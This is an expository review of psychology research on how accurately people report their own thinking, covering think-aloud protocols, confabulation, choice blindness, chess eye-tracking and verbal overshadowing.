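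People sorting strings can see each string, but people asked to describe the rules have no string to prompt them. In 1991, Zoltan Dienes and colleagues reduced this difference by showing people the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asking which letters could come next. People revealed more knowledge this way than in their free descriptions, and Shanks and St. John consider it enough to explain how they had sorted the strings. Reber and Allen had also learned a fair amount by asking people for reasons as they sorted. People gave a reason for 821 of 2,000 strings, most often about a pair of letters.

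However, someone might pick the next letter because it feels right, without knowing why. Shanks and St. John think this is unlikely when people have plenty of time to reflect, but they accept that something besides conscious knowledge may also influence the answers.

The same problem comes up in experiments where people learn to ignore a distracting shape that often appears in one place. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* grants that people who can point to this place afterwards may be going on a hunch, but objects that researchers have treated failure on the same test as evidence that the learning was unconscious. Failure is weak evidence of that if people can pass the test without awareness. Questions that give people more help will pick up more of what they know, but will also count more hunches as knowledge.

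### Giving the explanation to a newcomer

In *Insight without Awareness* (1989), Stanley, Mathews, Buss and Kotler-Cope avoided having to decide which specific questions to ask. They had people practise controlling a simulated system, such as the sugar factory, and asked them at intervals to explain aloud how to do it, for a partner they would never meet. New participants then used these explanations to try the task. This "teach-aloud" method measures how much usable knowledge the explanations contain, in whatever form. A tip about settling on 900 workers counts if it helps the new participants, even if no experimenter would have thought to ask for it.

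The learners' own control improved well before their explanations were much use to others. Some learners improved suddenly, but what they said just after the improvement helped newcomers no more than what they had said just before it. Their explanations became useful only after hundreds of turns.

The sugar factory players had more to report as they practised, whereas Taatgen and Lee's simulated air traffic controllers have less. The controllers began with written instructions and gradually stopped needing them, while the players began with no instructions and had to find their own words. Whether practice makes people more or less able to explain a skill may therefore depend on how they first learned it.

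Mathews and colleagues also tried the method on letter strings in 1989. The trained participants sorted the strings better than newcomers working from their instructions, which suggests the instructions left something out. Shanks and St. John reply that people explaining from memory are unlikely to think of everything they know. They also point out that the instructions consisted mainly of letter pairs and other short sequences, which is what people should report if they had learned fragments.

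Newcomers could also fail because they can't act on a good explanation. Berry and Broadbent's instructed participants had essentially the whole equation in words, and it didn't help them control the system. So the teach-aloud method can't show that a learner was unable to report something, though it does show how far someone else could get with the learner's words alone, which is often what the reader of an explanation needs to know.

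### Where the dispute stands

In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks expanded the two requirements to four. They kept sensitivity, renamed the information requirement "relevance", and added reliability and immediacy. Reliability means that irrelevant pressures, such as a wish to look good, should not affect the answers. Immediacy means that the experimenter should ask during the behaviour or as soon as possible afterwards. They reviewed several areas of research by these standards and found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences affect decisions.

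Asking immediately can also change what people notice. Shanks and St. John cite an experiment by Baeyens and colleagues in which people saw pairs of pictures and later had to say which pictures had gone together. Participants seemed to be aware of 18% of the pairings if nobody had asked about them during the learning stage, and 77% if someone had. The early questions had drawn attention to the pairings, so the answers were poor evidence of what people notice when nobody asks.

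Some commentators accepted the advice on method but not the conclusion. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, thought scepticism about unconscious processes was unwarranted. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that researchers often use weak measures of what people know, and added that the field has perverse incentives. Such incentives could arise because a researcher who hopes to find unconscious knowledge is more likely to succeed with a bad question. Uhlmann, in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, pointed out that it is difficult to prove that awareness is absent. No test can rule out every trace of awareness, so a strict enough sceptic can always doubt that the knowledge is unconscious. But failing to prove that some knowledge is unconscious doesn't show that it is conscious.

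More recent criticism concerns the statistics. When people fail to recognise some words from a list they studied, researchers often compare these missed words with new words that people also called new, and attribute any difference in people's responses to unconscious memory. Lee, Berry and Shanks (2024), in *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes*, show that this doesn't follow. People's answers vary from one occasion to the next, and they would have recognised some of the missed words on another try. On average, then, people are more aware of having seen the missed words than the new ones, even though they called both new. Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, had already proposed a possible solution to this kind of problem. The finding that people sort strings well while "guessing" may have a similar weakness,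 since some of them may have had a faint idea that they didn't trust.

*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) raises the possibility that people can't report some processes only because they have never paid attention to them. An experimenter could test this by directing people's attention to a process and checking whether their reports then matched an objective measurement more closely. The paper notes that researchers have done very little of this. Reed and colleagues' last experiment with ball catchers came close to such a test, and most of the catchers misdescribed their own gaze even though they had been attending to it.

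## Thinking aloud: what can be reported without changing the thinking

Attention is also central to the most influential theory of when to trust people's accounts of their own thinking. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report what they are attending to during a task but have to guess at most of the rest. Many psychologists at the time dismissed such reports as introspection, a method their field had largely given up. Ericsson and Simon thought this was inconsistent, because the same psychologists readily accepted the answer a person gave to a problem but distrusted what she said while solving it.

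### What people have in mind during a sum

The theory relies on the standard distinction between short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory holds only a few items, perhaps four, and can lose them within seconds when attention shifts. Long-term memory holds far more, but a person has to retrieve something from it before she can talk about it. Ericsson and Simon use "heeded information" to mean whatever a person is attending to at a given moment and so has in short-term memory.

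Suppose a woman multiplies 36 by 24 in her head. She starts with 4 × 36. Four sixes are 24, so she keeps the 4 and carries the 2. Four threes are 12, and the carried 2 makes 14, so she has 144. She then works out that 20 × 36 is 720, adds the two results and gets 864. She holds each number in mind for a moment, so she could say it aloud. But she couldn't say how she knows that four sixes are 24, because the answer comes to her from long-term memory. Ericsson and Simon did not expect people to report steps shorter than a second or two.

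Practice makes reports even less detailed, for much the same reason that Taatgen and Lee give. If the woman sold goods in boxes of 36 and customers often ordered 24 boxes, she might think of 864 straight away and have no steps to report.

### Three levels of report

The theory sorts reports by how much work it takes to put the thought into words. At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person only has to say them. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives typical remarks from people doing this sum, such as "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "one forty four". They make little sense to anyone who isn't following the arithmetic, because the speaker isn't trying to inform a listener.

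At Level 2, the person has to find words for thoughts that aren't verbal. Suppose the woman's brother does the sum by picturing the digits in columns. He can describe the picture, but this takes time, and he may fall silent when the arithmetic gets hard.

At Level 3, the person has to do more than put the thought into words. An experimenter might ask the woman to mention only the carries, so that she has to check each thought against the instruction, or ask her why she split 24 into 20 and 4. She may never have considered this, so she has to come up with a reason, and she may forget the 144 while she does. Or she may notice that 25 × 36 is 900 and that she only needs to subtract 36. Either way, she is no longer doing the sum as she would have in silence.

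So Level 1 talk should change neither the steps nor the speed of the work. Level 2 talk may slow people down and leave gaps in their reports, but they should still go through the same steps. Level 3 talk can change the steps, unless the person would have thought of the requested information anyway. People should be able to report very little about skills that have become automatic.

The theory also predicts when reports will be false. Someone who never attended to a thing can't remember it, so she has to infer an answer if an experimenter asks about it. This was Ericsson and Simon's main reply to Nisbett and Wilson (1977). *Telling More Than We Can Know* had argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Delay also makes reports less reliable. Just after a short task, some of what a person was thinking is still in short-term memory, but after fifty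 similar problems she may mix them up, or describe how she thinks one ought to solve them.

### Reports as evidence

Ericsson and Simon treated a person's report of their thinking as behaviour, like an eye movement or a reaction time, and wanted theories of thinking to explain why the person said it. They denied that a report has any "privileged status as a direct observation" of the mind.

How much a report proves then depends on how else the person could have produced it. If an experimenter asks someone whether she set an intermediate goal while solving a puzzle, she could easily say yes without remembering anything. Her report is better evidence if she says during the puzzle, without being asked, that she is trying to get the top row right first, and her next moves do that. This is hard to explain unless she had the goal in mind.

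Experimenters can also compare what people say with what they do next. Ericsson and Simon found only one study that claimed to show people's running reports contradicting their behaviour. In that study, William Verplanck and Stuart Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people seemed to show tacit knowledge, because they put 71.8% of the cards in the right pile but stated the correct rule, or one closely related to it, on only 48.4% of trials.

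But with only two piles, guesses are right half the time. Someone who knew the answer 43.6% of the time and guessed the rest would be right 71.8% of the time (43.6 + 28.2), so people had stated about as much as they knew. Dulany, whose work on murmured approval had exposed a similar mistake, repeated the experiment with a colleague and looked at each trial separately. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, people put the card where they had said they would.

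### Talking compared with silence

Agreement between words and actions doesn't show that people would have done the same in silence. The evidence available in 1980 was modest but mostly suggested that they would. In a 1973 experiment by Karpf, people had to work out which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or colour, determined the correct choice. Forty thought aloud and 20 worked silently. The two groups solved about as many problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer, as one would expect of Level 2 talk.

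People can get equal scores with different methods, so a comparison by Newell and Simon is more informative. They recorded every step, including dead ends, that seven people took while thinking aloud about proofs in logic, and compared these with the steps of 64 people who had worked silently elsewhere. Both groups tried much the same approaches about equally often. In a study of a sliding-tile puzzle, people who thought aloud made more moves on the first few problems, perhaps because they planned less. But they also told the experimenter their moves while the silent group typed them, so the result is less clear.

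Asking for reasons had larger effects. In the Tower of Hanoi, players move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Gagné and Smith had some people give a reason for every move while they practised with two to five disks. They then solved a six-disk version faster and in fewer moves than people who had practised without giving reasons. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey, people told to state their reasons silently to themselves did as well as those who spoke. Having to find a reason apparently helped, whether or not people said it aloud.

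Explaining may affect experts differently, because they do more of their thinking without attending to it. In an unpublished study that Ericsson and Simon describe, clinical psychologists judged one series of patient profiles and later another. Some had to talk during the second series, and the experimenter asked them to explain more where a profile seemed to need it. These psychologists took two or three times as long as those who worked silently, and they seemed to depart more from how they had weighed the information in the first series. Ericsson and Simon suggest that explaining turned quick recognition into deliberate reasoning.

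### Later versions of the theory

Ericsson and Simon expanded the article into a book, *Protocol Analysis*, in 1984 and revised it in 1993. They kept the theory but were more specific about its limits. The 1984 edition warned that stopping to speak could disrupt tasks in which people must keep rehearsing partial results to remember them. The 1993 edition added about thirty new studies and reserved the term "thinking aloud" for Levels 1 and 2.

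They also developed a procedure to keep people from slipping into Level 3. The experimenter tells people to concentrate on the task and voice their thoughts without describing or explaining them to anyone. People then practise on easy problems, because many, especially students, are used to explaining themselves to a listener. In 1998, Ericsson and Simon wrote that no study using these instructions had found a change in the sequence of people's thoughts.

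They also reported that experts who think aloud talk about planning and weighing alternatives, and concluded that experts have not automated their thinking. This seems to conflict with the evidence from typists, but the experts in these studies had different tasks, such as choosing a move in an unfamiliar chess position, which gives even a grandmaster something to work out. A person can do the routine parts of a job automatically and still deliberate about the rest, as Taatgen and Lee's theory predicts. Even grandmasters' reports have gaps, since players who recognise a good move immediately tend not to mention what made them recognise it.

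The theory could become impossible to refute. Peter Smagorinsky, an education researcher, had argued that putting thoughts into speech develops them further. Ericsson and Simon replied that his examples contained explanations for a listener, which made them Level 3 talk, where the theory allows for such changes. They may have been right about his examples, but if every change in thinking counts as proof that the talk was Level 3, no experiment could show that Level 1 or 2 talk changes thinking. Experimenters therefore have to say in which tasks talking should leave thinking unchanged before they see the results.

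### Four tasks chosen in advance

In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had twenty-four students solve anagrams, add three three-digit numbers in their heads, complete visual patterns from the Raven's matrices intelligence test, and choose the better of two gambles. In one pair of gambles, the students had to work out that a 54% chance of winning $4.30 was worth slightly more on average than a 32% chance of winning $6.90 ($2.32 against $2.21). Each student did one task in silence and another while thinking aloud, and reported on the other two afterwards.

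According to the theory, thinking aloud should not have affected accuracy on the anagrams or the gambles. The risk was greater on the matrices, where students had to put pictures into words, and on the addition, where they had to remember partial sums. Accuracy on the addition did fall by 14 percentage points, much as the 1984 book had warned, but accuracy on the gambles rose by 20 points. The matrices showed no reliable change at all. Accuracy on the anagrams didn't change reliably either, though students took 44% longer over them.

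Russo and colleagues suggest that the students may have tried harder on the gambles because someone was listening. Multiplying probabilities by dollars is tedious, and people left to themselves take shortcuts. If so, the listener improved their choices rather than the talking, and thinking aloud into a recorder in an empty room might have no such effect. The experiment can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of being heard. It also had only six students in each condition of each task, so a few unusually good at arithmetic could have considerably affected the results.

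Reports given afterwards did badly. Students who saw only their own answer while recalling how they had reached it made 25% fewer statements about the addition than students who thought aloud, and 74% fewer about the matrices. When they were also shown the problem again, they mentioned too many steps, an average of 5.2 low-level steps for each addition problem compared with 3.6 for students thinking aloud. Russo and colleagues suspect that they were looking at the sum and working out what the steps must have been, though they may have remembered steps that the others had no time to say.

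They concluded that experimenters couldn't yet predict from theory when thinking aloud was safe, and should check by including a group that worked silently. They didn't advise giving up the method, because they thought nothing else revealed as much about how people solve a problem.

### Ninety-four studies

In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best published a meta-analysis of 94 studies that compared people thinking aloud with people working silently. The studies had about 3,500 participants, according to *How do people interpret information about colorectal cancer screening*. People who only had to voice their thoughts performed no differently on average from those who worked silently, but people who also had to explain their thoughts performed better, according to *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019).

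On average, having to explain their thinking helps people think better, although people tend to worry that it will interfere. Ericsson and Simon suggest that people who must explain themselves prefer orderly methods because these are easier to put into words. They cite an experiment by Michelene Chi and colleagues in which students who had to explain a text to themselves understood and remembered it better than other students. Such explanations are good for learning but can mislead a researcher, who sees a more careful version of the person's usual thinking.

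An average of no effect can also result from effects that cancel out. Russo and colleagues' two significant results average to a gain of three points, though neither was close to that. In an earlier experiment by Fox and Neil Charness, older adults who thought aloud scored the equivalent of 11 IQ points higher on Raven's matrices, even though nobody had asked them to explain anything. Younger adults didn't improve, and thinking aloud made no difference to three other tasks, including mental multiplication. Fox and Charness had supposed that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but found no sign of this, and Double and Birney think the cause is still unclear.

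A good deal of evidence also suggests that describing some things, such as a face, makes people worse at a later task. Ericsson (2002) replied that these experimenters told people what to describe, whereas his procedure lets them say whatever comes to mind. This is a reasonable answer about faces, but some experimenters have also reported that thinking aloud makes people worse at solving insight puzzles.

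Two individual experiments also found that thinking aloud made little difference to people's answers. In *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research*, a computer recorded what information people looked up before making a judgment. Those who thought aloud took longer, but they looked up about as much information, in the same pattern, and were as accurate. The lookup record is better evidence than scores alone because it captures part of the process without relying on what people said.

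Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, randomly assigned 99 people to think aloud or work silently on ten trick questions. One question was what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. Many people think "first", but the answer is second. Thinking aloud did not detectably change how many questions people got right or how often they gave the tempting wrong answer. But after each question, the researchers asked participants whether the tempting answer had occurred to them, which could have made the silent group more reflective too.

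### A think-aloud study with 640 people

Most think-aloud studies have been small because someone has to transcribe the recordings and work out what each person was doing. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated this work. In the study, 640 people thought aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. From 2, 3, 5 and 9, for example, you can make (9 − 5) × 2 × 3. Another 60 people played without having to talk. Everyone got ten problems and three minutes for each, and software reminded people in the think-aloud group to speak up if they had been too quiet.

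A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then turned each transcript into a map of the search, showing the numbers available to the player at each point and the operations the player tried. Two of the researchers each spent about eight hours mapping the same 50 recordings themselves. At that pace, the 4,947 usable recordings would have taken 816 hours. The model mapped them in under two hours for $74. Its maps agreed with the researchers' maps somewhat less well than the two researchers' maps agreed with each other.

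People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% for people who didn't. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). Those who thought aloud also took about seven seconds longer on average (125.1 seconds against 117.7), which was significant. Because of the time limit, being slower could by itself have reduced the number of problems they solved, even if they reasoned in the same way.

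Wurgaft and colleagues looked for a change in the reasoning by checking whether the same problems were hard for both groups. If talking had made people switch to a different method, some problems would probably have become easier and others harder. The correlation between the groups' success rates on each problem was 0.79, compared with 0.83 between random halves of the talking group, so the groups differed no more than one would expect by chance. This is fairly reassuring, but the same problems can be hard under two different methods, and the silent group left no record of its steps.

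The groups also differed because Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 recordings, almost a fifth of the total, that contained nothing relevant to the game. They couldn't screen the silent group this way, so it may have included similar people. Some of the discarded recordings may have come from players who were concentrating too hard to talk, and others from players who weren't trying.

### What people leave out

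Thinking aloud can leave the work unchanged and still produce an incomplete report. Wurgaft and colleagues make this point about their own recordings, citing Timothy Wilson's "The Proper Protocol" (*Psychological Science* 5(5), 1994). Ericsson and Simon largely agree. They accept that people stop talking when a task becomes difficult, and cite Karl Duncker's advice to trust a report for what it contains but not for what it omits.

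They answer that an incomplete report can still be useful if the researcher first works out the possible ways of doing the task. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 who says only "one forty four" and then "seven twenty" has left out most of her steps, but the two numbers fit the method of multiplying by 4 and then by 20, not that of subtracting 36 from 900. This works well for arithmetic, where a researcher can list most of the plausible methods, but less well when nobody knows the methods or when the thought is only a vague sense that something is wrong.

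In the Game of 24, a conclusion about players' thinking can depend heavily on what they leave unsaid. Some of the problems can be solved only by using division, and people solved 20% of these, compared with 59% of the others. According to the maps, 47% of those who failed such a problem never tried division. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that many players failed because division didn't occur to them. That is plausible, but some players may have considered it briefly and said nothing. An experimenter could test this by reminding half the players that they are allowed to divide. If most players already think of division, the reminder shouldn't help much.

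## Reasons people give for causes they did not notice

A researcher who knows the game can notice that a player never mentions division, but an omission is harder to notice when someone gives a plausible reason in its place. Psychologists call a sincere but false account of one's own reasons confabulation. Doctors first used the word for patients with memory disorders who described events that had never happened, but healthy people also confabulate.

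Suppose a woman buys a house because it smelled of fresh bread when she visited, but tells her husband she chose it for the garden. If she knows the smell was the reason, she is lying. If the garden also swayed her, her explanation is true but incomplete, like the antiques dealer's. If the garden made no difference but she sincerely believes it did, she is confabulating. Her husband hears the same sentence in all three cases. He would hear something different only if she had forgotten her reason and admitted it.

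### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

Polanyi said that people know more than they can tell. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people also tell more than they can know. Their argument has three steps:

1. Experiments show that something influenced people's choices or judgments, but people don't mention it and often deny it when asked.
2. People who have only read a description of the situation give much the same explanations as people who were in it.
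3. The readers can't have observed anyone's thinking, so they must rely on common beliefs about what causes what. The participants probably rely on the same beliefs, even if it feels to them like looking inward.

The best-known evidence for the first step comes from a study in which interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it had mattered, almost everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes.

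In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named things in various categories. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

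Some of the students may have explained their answers correctly. If 10% of students say "Tide" without any cue, about half of those who said it after learning the word pair would have said it anyway. Those the pair did influence may have needed both the pair and a mother who used Tide. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their cues may often have been necessary without being sufficient. The comparison shows that many explanations were incomplete, but it can't show which students gave false ones.

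When asked directly about the word pairs, only about a third of the students said the words had probably affected them. For each cue, Nisbett and Wilson compared the number who said this with an estimate of how many students it had really influenced. The number who reported an influence ranged from zero, for some cues, to 244% of the estimate.

An older experiment by Norman Maier shows more clearly how people can credit the wrong cause. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart to reach one while holding the other. When people got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they then thought of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he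 had found didn't help. All of these people said that the twirling had helped them, rather than the swinging cord.

### The same explanations from people who weren't there

For the second step, Nisbett and Wilson rely mainly on an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Participants read a file about a woman applying to work as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The files differed in five details, such as whether she had excellent grades, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated her in four ways and then said how the details had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw a file, only answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

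| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of her intelligence, but observers guessed those effects just as well (0.98). For the other three ratings, participants' reports had little to do with the real effects but closely matched the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation shows that someone has observed their own thinking only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows just the general situation.

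They accepted that people can be right about their reasons. Someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will give the right reason, because the cause is obvious and plausible. They also accepted that people know a good deal about themselves that observers don't, including what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do.

The experiments do not show how often people misjudge what influences them in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would do so. They admit, however, that they were no better at predicting what would influence the participants than the participants were at reporting it.

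### Replies

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also objected to the statistical tests in several of the studies. When they reanalysed the data from the job applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking. They recommended that researchers study when people have such access instead of whether they have it.

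Each correlation in the table compares averages for only five details, which is an obvious weakness. Averages can also hide correct reports. Suppose the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, and both said so. The average effect and the average reported effect would both be close to zero, so the averages would not show that both readers were right.

In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) argued that the findings could reflect what participants thought the experimenters wanted to hear. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded a similar problem with the stocking study, where people might have denied that position mattered to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner also considered the match between participants' explanations and observers' guesses a confounded test. An observer can guess that a swimmer got out of the sea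 because the water was cold, but the swimmer may know this without having to guess.

The match is better evidence when both groups are wrong, because it would be odd for participants who had observed their own thinking to make the same mistakes as people who had only read a one-line description. The low correlations in the table therefore matter more to the argument than the high one for intelligence.

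Newell and Shanks object that the stocking shoppers probably weren't responding to position itself. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggest that people may have looked at the stockings from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the later ones. If so, position mattered only because it determined the order in which people saw the stockings, and they were right to deny preferring the right-hand side of the table. The experimenter would have asked about the wrong thing, as with the people who moved from "emeralds" to "rubies" and had never thought about plurals. This explains the denials, but the stockings were identical, so a finer knit or weave still wasn't a good reason for choosing one.

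Ericsson and Simon reply that people can only guess about things they never attended to, which fits a shopper who was feeling the fabric and not thinking about position. According to their theory, she would have done better to think aloud while comparing the stockings than to answer a Level 3 question about her reasons afterwards. While thinking aloud, she might have said that one pair felt rough, which could well have been a true report of her thoughts. This might have spared her a false explanation, but it would not have revealed the cause, because she still wouldn't have mentioned position.

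Ericsson and Simon want people to report thoughts such as "one forty four" during a multiplication. Nisbett and Wilson agree that people can report such intermediate results, and deny only that these results are the process that produced the answer. A psychology professor who solved Maier's problem reported imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson accept that the image may have come to mind, and even that it helped, but it doesn't explain how the professor got from two hanging cords to the idea of a pendulum.

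*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have misread the stocking case in two ways. They expect people to observe the causes of a decision, but introspection is about the deciding itself. They also confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or remembering it. A shopper could correctly report that she compared the pairs and hesitated between two of them without knowing what caused her final choice. If an interviewer then asks why she chose one, she has to remember and reason, so any mistake may not be one of introspection.

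This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but not of the explanations people give. A shop manager who asks customers why they bought something wants to know what caused the sale. A wrong answer is equally unhelpful whether the mistake came from faulty reasoning or faulty introspection.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

The stocking display can show only that people as a group were wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals explaining a choice they hadn't made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

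The researchers excluded two participants who noticed the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, which left 354 swaps. People noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. In interviews afterwards, the researchers told participants about the swaps and let them pick out any photographs they thought had been switched. Even counting these later identifications, people detected no more than 26% of the swaps. They didn't detect significantly more when the two faces looked less alike. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had done this to them.

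Some people gave reasons that could not have been true, because they mentioned a feature of the face they had rejected that their chosen face lacked. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Johansson and colleagues use the term "specific confabulation" only for reasons of this kind. Other people gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. Many answers were too general to classify, because "nice face" could describe either woman.

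Three people who didn't know which photographs had been swapped rated the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. On average, explanations of swapped and unswapped choices scored about the same on all three. They were also about equally long, and participants were no more likely after a swap to say they had no reason. The one clear difference was that participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but they did so in only 5% of those explanations.

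Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly swapped jams and teas after shoppers had chosen their favourites, and found the same effect, which they call choice blindness. Shoppers who had picked one jam tasted the other and explained why they preferred it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

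Participants may have missed the swap because they had forgotten which face or jam they chose, and getting the wrong one hardly mattered to them. But someone who has forgotten her choice has no true memory of why she made it, and most people gave a reason anyway. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical possibility, that people also make up their reasons when nobody has swapped anything. The similar ratings don't establish this, because a person might remember why she chose one face and invent reasons only when handed another. The ratings do show that a listener would have trouble telling reasons given after a swap from reasons given without one.

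### Checking words against eye movements

Johansson and colleagues could identify false explanations because they knew which photograph each person had chosen. Nisbett and Wilson had counts of which stockings people picked, and Maier had tested each hint separately. In each case the researchers found the error by comparing people's words with a second source of evidence. With only a transcript, they would have had a set of sensible remarks about stockings, cords and faces. (Researchers have since used the same approach to find language models that omit a hint they relied on.)

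When experimenters can't plant a cause or swap a choice, they can sometimes record behaviour while people work. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked the eyes of expert chess players who had to find the quickest way for White to win. White could win in five moves with a smothered mate, a familiar pattern in which a knight attacks a king whose own pieces block its escape, or in three moves with a less familiar sequence.

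*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a chess experiment on *Einstellung*, the German word psychologists use when a familiar idea keeps people from finding a better one. The players, all well above average, spotted a smothered mate and said they were looking for something shorter, but none of them found the three-move win. A second group of the same standard saw the position with one black bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible, and all of them found the three-move win. It was therefore not too difficult for players at this level.

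The researchers measured how long the players looked at squares that mattered to only one of the two solutions. Players who had found the smothered mate said they were searching for an alternative, but throughout that time they kept looking at the smothered mate's squares and spent little time on those needed for the shorter win.

These players were less mistaken than the people who explained their choice of the wrong face. They may well have been trying to find another solution, as they said, but they didn't realise how much of their search was still going into the first one. A coach who heard only their words might conclude that they had looked carefully and that a shorter win was beyond their ability.

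Eye movements can also mislead. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave 17 experts and 17 novices a position with a good, familiar move and a better one elsewhere on the board. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move and kept looking at the area around it until they answered. The nine experts who found a better move gradually spent less time looking there, but they went back more often for short looks. Some later said in interviews that they had been considering how the new move would affect the pieces there.

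A player might therefore look at the familiar squares because he is stuck on the old idea or because he is working out the consequences of a new one. Total looking time doesn't distinguish between these, so Sheridan and Reingold recommend also counting how often a player looks back at those squares. They also found that players could resist a familiar move. In three other positions where the familiar move was a blunder, all of the experts and most of the novices rejected it and gradually looked elsewhere.

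## Verbal overshadowing: when describing makes people worse

The shoppers had already chosen when the interviewers asked them about the stockings, so a false explanation could mislead the listener but couldn't make the choice worse. Describing something before acting on it may be riskier. Psychologist Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler coined the term "verbal overshadowing" after finding the effect in people who had described a man's face. The finding was surprising because going over something in memory usually makes it easier to remember.

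### A bank robber's face

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a short video of a staged bank robbery. In their first experiment, people then spent 20 minutes on something unrelated before half of them wrote a detailed description of the robber's face and the others listed American states and their capitals. Everyone then looked at eight photographs and either tried to pick out the robber or said he wasn't there. Of those who had listed states, 64% picked the right man, and the figure was 25 percentage points lower among those who had described him.

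In their fourth experiment, people described the robber straight after the video and waited ten minutes before they saw the photographs. Of the people who hadn't described him, 71% picked him out correctly, compared with 49% of those who had.

Police usually have to ask witnesses what a criminal looked like, so the result had practical importance, and it became a staple of psychology textbooks. But the experiments were small, and in the fourth, the true difference could plausibly have been anything from less than one point to 44.

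### Thirty-one laboratories

Some researchers found the effect again, but Lovett, Small and Engstrom tried three times and found no difference. Meissner and Brigham (2001), in *A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification*, combined 29 comparisons with 2,018 participants. On average, describing a face reduced identification accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount, equivalent to about 12 percentage points. Gregory Francis later pointed out that the published experiments had produced more significant results than such small samples should, which suggests that some failures were not published and that the average may be too high.

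Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) settled much of this in their *Registered Replication Report*. Thirty-one laboratories in ten countries agreed on a procedure in advance, with Schooler's help, and used the original video and photographs. They meant to repeat the first experiment, but the procedure accidentally had people describe the robber before the 20-minute wait, as in the fourth experiment. One laboratory noticed the mistake before anyone had analysed the results, and twenty-two then ran the experiment again in the intended order.

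| Order of events | Drop in 1990 | Drop in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Video, description, wait, line-up | 22 points | 4 points |
| Video, wait, description, line-up | 25 points | 16 points |

Describers did worse in all 22 laboratories when the wait came before the description. When the wait came after it, they did better in ten of the 31 laboratories, and no single laboratory's result was clearly different from zero. The overall drop in that version was four points, with a margin of error that put it between roughly one and seven, and it was detectable only because there were so many participants altogether. If the laboratories had run only this version, which had the wait in the wrong place by mistake, many readers would probably have concluded that verbal overshadowing hardly exists.

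### Why the timing might matter

Moving the description changes both how long people wait between seeing the robber and describing him, and how long they wait between describing him and seeing the photographs. Alogna and colleagues point out that their experiments can't separate the effects of the two delays.

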